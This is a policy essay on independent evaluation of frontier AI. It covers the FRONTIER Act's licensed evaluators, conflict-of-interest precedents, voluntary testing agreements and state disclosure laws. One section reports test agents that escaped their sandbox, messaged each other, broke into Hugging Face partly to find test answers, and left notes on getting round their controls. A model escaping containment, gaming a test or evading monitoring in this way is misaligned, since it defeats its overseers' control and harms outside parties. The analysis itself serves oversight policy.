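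These emergency powers have no delayed starting date, but developers would not need an IVO until a year after the first one with capacity to take on work received its licence. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first such licence followed on 1 October, the duty would begin in October 2028. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would have no licensed evaluator inside the company to recommend doing so.

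### What would the bill do to state laws?

The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of this clause.

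The Massachusetts Senate has its own provision for independent evaluation. Any duty it placed on developers to have outsiders assess catastrophic risks would clearly be pre-empted. Pre-emption would spare companies two different assessments of the same model. It would also prevent Massachusetts from trying other approaches, such as choosing the evaluators itself, so nobody would learn whether they worked better.

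State attorneys general could opt in to receive IVO reports and sue for penalties, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take priority. State enforcement would help protect against a federal administration that prefers not to enforce the law, but it wouldn't let states require more than federal law does.

### How far has the bill got?

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). One of them, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Another, Suhas Subramanyam, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect".

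The U.S. House of Representatives sent the bill to two committees the same day. In August, Subramanyam was pushing for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). AI legislation was moving slowly in general, and by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 4 December Congress was considering a revised FRONTIER Act with a broader power to block dangerous models, but it had not become law.

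OpenAI's position changed during the same period. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 10 September 2026) reported that the company wanted compulsory rules, including independent assessment and evaluation "gates" before release. Five days later, at a meeting with lawmakers, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported the FRONTIER Act's independent reviews. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

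OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill. Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026) quotes Lehane as telling the sponsors that "we can support" the IVO system. This support is significant because the system would cost OpenAI money and open its records to outsiders. But a company can more easily welcome an evaluator that it will choose itself.

### Hassabis's industry-funded body

Hassabis's plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American securities industry's self-regulator. AI companies would fund the new body. Participation would be voluntary at first and mandatory later.

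FINRA is a private nonprofit, funded by member fees, that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines brokers, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. Although FINRA is called a "self-regulator", the government supervises it closely. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve most of its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join.

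An industry-funded AI testing body could come closer than a government agency to matching developers' salaries. It could also employ permanent staff, who would not lose their jobs if one developer disliked a report. A developer would pay its fee to the body instead of to an evaluator it had picked, which would remove the most direct conflict of interest.

FINRA is a weaker precedent than it looks because it has far more members than an AI testing body would. No single brokerage can do much damage to FINRA's finances by objecting to an inspection. If five AI developers shared the cost of a testing body equally, each would provide 20 per cent of its budget, and while membership was voluntary, any of them could leave after a bad report. The body's managers would therefore have a financial reason to soften their findings.

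Nuclear power offers a closer comparison. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect each other's plants. All the operators belong to it, and its ratings can affect what they pay for insurance. They cooperate partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers have a similar shared interest in avoiding a disaster. However, most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost nothing by teaching another utility to run a reactor safely, while AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. A government regulator that could shut down plants also backed the institute.

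Compulsory membership does not guarantee good inspections either. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud. It had not followed them up properly, partly because it was unsure whether it had authority over the products he sold. An AI body would need clear authority over the models that developers use internally, or it could make the same mistake.

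The voluntary stage would give the body time to hire people and try out its methods. But companies that had already gained public credit for joining voluntarily would have little reason to agree to the mandatory stage. A statute could solve this by setting in advance the date the mandatory stage begins and the government's power to approve the body's rules and appoint some of its directors.

### Why use private evaluators at all?

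Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, made the general case for private evaluators in 2019, calling the approach "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results instead of prescribing the tests.

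This suits a field where the methods are immature and any test written into law would soon be out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, one IVO might rely on human experts, another on automated attacks and a third on reading a model's activations. If one approach found faults that the others missed, the Under Secretary could make that approach a condition of every licence. A single agency has fewer chances to discover that its own method is worse.

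Another argument for private evaluators is that they would be more independent of politics. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A private evaluator with its own reputation could contradict an administration that wanted to favor or punish a company. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who grants and revokes IVO licences, so an evaluator that embarrassed the administration might worry about losing its licence.

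Fatima Faisal Khan objects that roughly five frontier developers don't create enough work to justify a private testing industry, and the objection also applies here. Competition requires several sellers, each with enough work to keep its specialists. Five contracts divided among three IVOs would leave at least one IVO with a single client. If that client paid $10 million a year, the IVO could hardly afford to lose it.

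The most important condition is that evaluators compete on the quality of their testing. Customers in an ordinary market want a good product, but a developer may prefer an evaluator that is quick, polite and easily satisfied. Regulatory markets work only if the government can tell good evaluators from lenient ones and removes the lenient ones, because otherwise competition will reward leniency and make testing worse.

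### What happened when other companies paid their judges

Auditors paid by their clients can fail, as Arthur Andersen did with the energy company Enron in the 1990s, although financial auditing is the usual example of a profession that stays honest under that arrangement. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and both companies collapsed soon afterwards.

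Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, funded by compulsory fees on companies and brokers. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, through a committee of independent directors. In its 2024 inspections, the board found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in about 39 per cent of the audits it reviewed. It tends to pick difficult audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Even so, after more than 20 years of reform, auditors' work still needs checking.

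Credit rating agencies faced fewer checks before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and could switch agencies if they expected a poor rating. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. The conflict of interest was one cause, and another was that the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. An AI evaluator could likewise have a reason to be lenient and a method too weak to correct for it.

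Choosing the judge can do harm even when every judge is honest. Suppose five IVOs each have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a model's safeguards are inadequate, and their mistakes are unrelated. An IVO picked at random will wrongly approve the model 20 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five would approve it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A developer that could predict which IVO was likely to approve would therefore get a bad model approved about two-thirds of the time. It could learn a lot from the methods each IVO submits for its licence, from past reports, or from an informal conversation before signing the contract.

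The certification of the 737 MAX was a more extreme case, because many of the people assessing the plane were Boeing's own employees. An IVO would be further removed from the developer. But like the FAA, it would depend on the company's staff to explain unfamiliar systems, and it might also hope to keep the same client for years.

### Would different rules on hiring and payment help?

The best evidence comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and they chose and paid these auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year experiment covering 473 factories, and published the results in 2013.

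Half of the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. It sent other people to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year it paid auditors more for accurate readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The new arrangement made auditors 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit. Factories under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution.

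This is strong evidence that the arrangement matters, but the experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The measurements were also easy to repeat, because anyone with the right equipment can test a chimney's emissions. An official checking an AI evaluation would have to repeat weeks of expert work, and might get a different answer even if the first evaluator was honest.

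The FRONTIER Act does not include most of the Gujarat reforms. For the annual compliance audit, it bars the developer from making payment, or the amount, depend on the result, and it bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The section on IVOs has no such rules and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations, although their judgments would matter more than the auditor's.

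A ban on payment by result would not do much by itself. Arthur Andersen's audit fee did not depend on approving Enron's accounts, but it had to approve them to keep Enron as a client. If an IVO earns $10 million a year from a developer and expects to stay for five years, a harsh report that halves its chance of renewal after the first year costs it an expected $20 million. A single non-renewable term of, say, three years would remove that pressure, but each new IVO would have to spend months learning the developer's systems.

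Pooled funding would be cheap. Assessing five developers at $10 million each would cost $50 million a year. A company only just inside the bill's top tier would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, and its $10 million share would be 0.3 per cent of that. The government could collect the money as a fee and pay the IVOs, as the Gujarat regulator did. The bill already charges developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registration.

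Random assignment would keep developers from choosing a lenient IVO, which pooled funding alone would not do. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law ordered a study first, and the SEC never set up such a system. Assignment would also be awkward with few evaluators, since the one chosen might know little about biology or employ someone who used to work for the developer. The Under Secretary could draw only from qualified IVOs without conflicts, and let them subcontract specialized work, as the bill already allows.

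Anthropic's framework would hold the developer accountable for using an unsuitable evaluator, which gives the developer a reason to avoid an obviously compromised one. But the agency would judge the evaluator's independence after the developer had chosen it, perhaps when the model was already on sale. Licensing checks independence beforehand, and a good law would probably use both licensing and developer accountability.

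### Would the threat of losing a licence be enough?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. This exception gives IVOs an incentive to document the faults they find.

A lenient independent verification organisation (IVO) may go unnoticed for many years. Suppose it approves five models, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a visible disaster because its safeguards are poor. The chance of at least one such disaster in a given year is about 5 per cent, so it would take about 20 years on average for one to expose the IVO. For most of that time, its record would look as good as a careful IVO's.

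Repeating some assessments would expose lenient IVOs much sooner. If the Under Secretary had a second team repeat one assessment in five, chosen at random, an IVO that wrote four reports a year would face at least one repeat in a year with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 per cent

The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce or validate findings. It doesn't require a different IVO to do them, so the same evaluator could confirm its own work. It also sets no minimum number, so an overworked official might order none.

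Regulators could also test the IVOs directly. American medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents the examiners already know, and can lose the right to perform a test if they get too many wrong. CAISI could similarly plant a backdoor or a dangerous ability in a model, give it to each IVO along with several clean ones, and count the misses and false alarms. Anthropic's hidden-objectives exercise shows that this is possible. The results would show which IVOs can find a fault when they try, but not how an IVO behaves when a paying client is unhappy.

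Liability could be another incentive, but the bill mostly removes it. People harmed in a catastrophe could not sue the IVO that had assessed the model unless it had caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. They would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would by definition be protected from such suits. The standard comes from a law that protects makers of emergency medical products.

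Some protection is reasonable, because an IVO with $20 million in revenue could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and without immunity perhaps nobody would take the job or insure those who did. But the bill protects evaluators even when they are careless. It could instead cap damages at several years' fees and let victims sue for gross negligence. The bill also prohibits IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so, so the main penalties would be loss of the licence and liability under general fraud law.

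Regulators may hesitate to revoke a licence when there are few alternatives. Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four. When prosecutors found that KPMG, one of those four, had sold illegal tax shelters, they settled with it in 2005 instead of risking a conviction that might have left three. With only three IVOs in the country, the Under Secretary would face the same choice much sooner. Threats of smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on new clients, would be more believable.

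### How many qualified evaluators exist?

No IVO has a licence, because the law that would create the licences has not passed. The 19 organizations whose experts met the EU's AI Office in July give a rough idea of the size of the field, though attending the meeting does not show that an organization is qualified. Few of those that specialize in testing can cover everything an IVO would have to judge. SecureBio has expertise in biology and Apollo Research in AI deception, but an IVO would also need people who understand cybersecurity, corporate governance and the physical protection of model weights.

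If each of five developers needed a resident team of 15, the system would employ 75 specialists. The United States probably has 75 people who can do this work, but it is harder to find 75 who also hold no shares in an AI company, have not recently worked for one and do not expect to, because the developers have hired so much of the talent.

Large accounting firms have the staff to organize such teams, and could subcontract the technical tests. But some already do business with the developers. PwC, for example, became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding it independent of the AI industry, and a firm that sells a developer's products should fail that test. As a check on such problems, the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on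 the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

The public also can't tell from a licence how thorough an assessment was. One IVO might spend three weeks reading one developer's documents and another might keep a team inside another developer all year, and both developers could announce that they had passed. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference visible.

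AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, with fairly limited access to private information, and roughly matches the best current practice. At AAL-2 the auditors see more of the company and take less on trust, and AAL-3 goes further on both counts. AAL-4 means continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditors. Countries would want that level of confidence before relying on each other's promises in a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

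The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the model is. One developer could fail an AAL-3 audit while another passed an AAL-1 audit because the auditors had not seen the part of the company where the problem was. Companies would probably advertise their level as a safety grade, so any law that used the levels should require companies to publish the audit's findings alongside the level.

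The FRONTIER Act's access rights would allow an IVO to exceed AAL-1, because it could see unredacted records and stay in contact with the company between reports. AAL-4 isn't yet achievable, because evaluators can't reliably tell when a model is hiding something, let alone when a company is. The bill requires each report to describe the materials reviewed, the methods used and any limits on the IVO's work. The Under Secretary could use that information to assign each assessment a level, so that the IVO and its client wouldn't set it themselves.

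## Have voluntary testing and disclosure rules been enough?

No American law yet requires developers to hire the kind of evaluator that the FRONTIER Act describes. The federal government tests frontier models under agreements that any developer can decline, and three states have passed laws that make developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Testers working under the agreements have found faults, and developers have fixed some of them. But the best-documented AI accident of 2026 mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and neither the agreements nor the state laws required anyone outside the company to examine it first.

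### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic made their first testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month, some on models that are still unreleased (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

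Developers often give CAISI access to versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. SecureBio needed that kind of access to find the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The public learns much less. NIST's announcement mentions sharing information and improving products, but no duty to publish results. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI needed no agreement to do this, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. With closed American models, outsiders often depend on the developer to describe what CAISI found, as OpenAI did with two flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

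*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that CAISI is not independent of the industry, because it tests models only with developers' consent and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI is more independent than a developer's own staff because it has no product to sell, but it still has a reason not to embarrass a company whose permission it needs to test the next model. Hatheway would prefer a network of university and nonprofit institutes with their own computers and stable funding. She points to METR as a partial example, although METR also depends on developers for access and receives computing credits from them.

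President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created another voluntary arrangement. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" in the firm's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

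The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so officials may see a model well before ordinary customers do. But the benchmark for choosing which models qualify measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone grow a pathogen would not be covered. The order also doesn't specify any tests or a pass mark. It seems designed mainly to give the defenders of banks, hospitals and power grids a head start, which is useful but different from judging whether a model is safe to release. The government's access also comes with nondisclosure terms, so the public may hear little about what officials find.

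The order sets no penalty for companies that decline, and it expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or approval. Companies may still doubt that they can refuse freely, because ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### The September accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

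The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have now accepted. By 31 December, each company should have an internal safety-monitoring team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held an independent board committee meeting to review compliance. An auditor who started on 31 December might therefore have no standards to audit against for a month. The companies have no deadline for finishing an audit, and they hire the auditors themselves, which creates the same conflict of interest that weakened credit ratings before 2008.

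The Paris Call, which French President Macron hosted on 9 November, has more international support. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions.

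The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to "the absolute necessity of implementing rigorous evaluation standards", but the developers' commitment is weaker. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices". A company that currently gives outsiders a week with a chat interface could sign this without changing anything. Another commitment is more demanding and requires developers to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would be a real improvement if they did it. The Call sets no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was weak.

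Seven weeks earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Dutch government published that appeal and then signed the much milder Paris Call. The Paris Call may be milder partly because companies were involved, and they were unlikely to sign a demand for their own compulsory testing.

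| Company | CAISI agreement by May 2026 | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | None announced | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | None announced | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | None announced | No | No |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in all three columns. An American law could fill Meta's gap, but it would have much less influence over DeepSeek, whose models Americans can download from abroad.

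### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government by making some disclosures compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed on 19 December 2025, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (AI Law Tracker). Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026.

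| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State duties that a federal rule could satisfy | Incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports, framework and audit |

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it at least once a year. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model (Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*). They report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also takes reports from the public.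 The law protects employees who report dangers (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025).

None of this requires a developer to run any particular test. The developer decides how to assess its models and sets that out in its framework, which the law then requires it to follow. It must also summarize its risk assessments in its transparency report and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it can comply by reporting that it used none.

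The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the full set of duties, takes in that much in less than 18 hours. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California nearly had a much stricter law. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. It would also have capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of computation for a first violation and 30 per cent after that (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). For a model that cost $200 million to train, the caps would have been $20 million and then $60 million.

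New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments to align the two (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). The New York law exempts universities engaged in research and covers only models that developers build or operate at least partly in the state (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*).

Illinois made the biggest addition. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* describes a duty to file annual reports summarizing independent safety testing, while Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) calls the same duty an independent third-party audit. An auditor might read a company's records to confirm that it followed its own framework, without testing the model. If Illinois accepts audits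 of that kind, its requirement will resemble the narrow annual audit in the FRONTIER Act more than an evaluation by SecureBio or METR.

All three states have prepared for a federal law. A state agency can recognize a federal requirement that is at least roughly as strict as its own, and developers may then follow the federal one instead. A developer that does so and breaks the federal requirement also breaks state law. Illinois could therefore accept a federal audit in place of its own, which would spare companies duplicate work without Congress having to override the state's law.

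### How the disclosure laws are working

The best evidence comes from California, where SB 53 has been in force for 11 months. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce the missing evidence. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the basis for them, and government bodies are then supposed to verify their claims.

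The companies' part of that arrangement is further along than the government's. Ziosi and her colleagues think California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Without the first two, officials will have trouble verifying much. The group still considers SB 53 a critical first step. One of its members has since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates, and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

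In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That pace of change is a good reason not to write today's hacking tests into a statute. It is a weaker reason to reject independent checking, because a law can require an outsider to examine the evidence without specifying the tests, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

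Critics of SB 53 focus on its lack of verification. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That is slightly too harsh, since the largest developers must also summarize their assessment results. But the developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes the summary. A developer that gave its model one attempt at each practice network instead of 20 could publish an accurate but badly misleading score, and the attorney general would have no second result to compare it with.

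Disclosure has had some wider effects. New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around them that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it thought developers should be open about how they manage risk and because the law left them free to choose their methods (Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025)). Companies could once quietly abandon their published policies, but they now risk a fine for doing so, even if it is a small one.

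### What happened in the summer's break-in

The July incident at OpenAI is the best test so far of both kinds of arrangement. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using versions with fewer safeguards than customers get. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, some of them to look for the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model.

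OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this timeline of the incident. One of the company's teams noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what those signs meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers from 11 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company connected the two events the next day and publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

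OpenAI took substantial steps without a court order. It voluntarily disclosed well within California's 15-day deadline, then let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, investigate the models' behavior and publish their own report. It also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

But about eight weeks passed between the first warning signs and the public disclosure, during which nobody outside OpenAI could act on them. A pre-release test would not have helped, because the company had no plan to release the main model. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) notes that developers often run models internally that are more advanced than their public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards. Narayan proposes that states share confidential safety reports through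 a platform that financial regulators already use.

California's law might not have required a report even after the break-in. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if the loss causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in hurt nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that a hacking evaluation is such a test. The state's lawyers could have replied that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sealed environment, not escapes from it. Whether a company must report the year's most serious incident should not depend on that argument.

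### The coalition's letter to the Senate

On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals cited the summer's events in a letter to Senate leaders arguing for compulsory rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and Alex Bores, the New York legislator who introduced the RAISE Act. They wanted the government to set enforceable safety standards and require independent evaluations before companies use models, even internally. They also asked Congress to let states keep stricter rules.

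The letter refers to a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" without naming any. The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits, since agents working on different tasks divided up the work and followed each other's instructions. A second serious incident, in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations, was not obviously multi-agent. In a third, according to the newsletter attacksurfaceai, OpenAI temporarily paused another internal model after milder attempts to get around its controls. Three such events in one summer can fairly be called a wave, but it is not established that all of them were multi-agent.

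The letter's "multiple whistleblower accounts" are harder to confirm. The same newsletter quotes one anonymous OpenAI insider, who said "related incidents have been happening for a while" and reportedly described agents leaving notes about how to get around the company's controls. An anonymous quotation in a newsletter is weak evidence, but OpenAI's own report partly supports it by dating the first message between agents to 12 May, two months before the break-in.

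The signatories also complain that companies "have not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models. When they wrote this, OpenAI had already published a detailed account of the July events, including its failure to act on the early signs. But their complaint is fair for May to July, and the EU's AI Office found that the first documents OpenAI and Anthropic handed over were insufficient.

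The incident is good evidence for the signatories' demands for oversight of internal models and earlier reporting, but less direct evidence for their demand for more testing, because it happened during a test. OpenAI calculated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the company had not switched such monitoring on for these evaluations. A rule requiring such monitoring might have prevented the break-in. An extra evaluation without it would have given the agents another opportunity to break in. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

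### The case for compulsion

The economic argument for compulsory testing is that the company that tests least can gain an advantage, while other people bear most of the risk. Suppose two developers have similar models ready, and thorough testing would take four more weeks. A company that releases alone during that time wins $100 million a week in business from its rival, or $400 million altogether. But skipping the tests raises the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point, an expected loss of

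0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

Suppose one of two AI developers could gain $400 million at the other's expense by skipping safety tests, but doing so would add $500 million in expected damage. If the company would pay only a tenth of that damage, because it would go bankrupt or victims could not prove their case, it would still come out $350 million ahead. The public would gain nothing from the shift of money between companies and would bear most of the added risk. If both developers skipped the tests, neither would gain an advantage, and each would be $50 million worse off than if both had tested. Requiring both to test would remove the incentive to skip, which may be one reason some developers now support rules for the whole industry.

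Companies do not always behave as this example predicts. OpenAI held back its largest training run at what it called significant cost, and Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos in the spring because of its hacking abilities. Hatheway responds that a safety regime "that depends on which CEO is in charge" is not a safety regime. OpenAI's pause also came after a public embarrassment, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do without public scrutiny.

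Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to hold back training or release if a model became dangerous before the required safeguards were ready. The new version dropped that unilateral commitment and now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of its plans are now public goals "rather than being hard commitments", and Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them.

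The company gave other reasons besides the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments and other developers to act too, but federal action had been slow. It also thought a single company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

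This is strong evidence that a promise to pause is unlikely to last when competitors have made none. SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the change, because it lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic explained its reasons at length. The episode is weaker evidence for any particular statute. If nobody can yet secure model weights against a major intelligence service, a law that required it would either go unenforced or stop the most advanced development. Some supporters of such a law would welcome a stop, but they should argue for it openly.

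### The case for relying on cooperation

Defenders of voluntary testing point out that it started quickly. The government was evaluating unreleased models under agreements that required no new legislation, and the June order gave officials 60 days to design a framework. New York's law takes effect just over a year after Hochul signed it. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about elevenfold in that time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), published a month before the order, argued that existing powers allowed such testing and that it was unclear what authority the president had to compel it.

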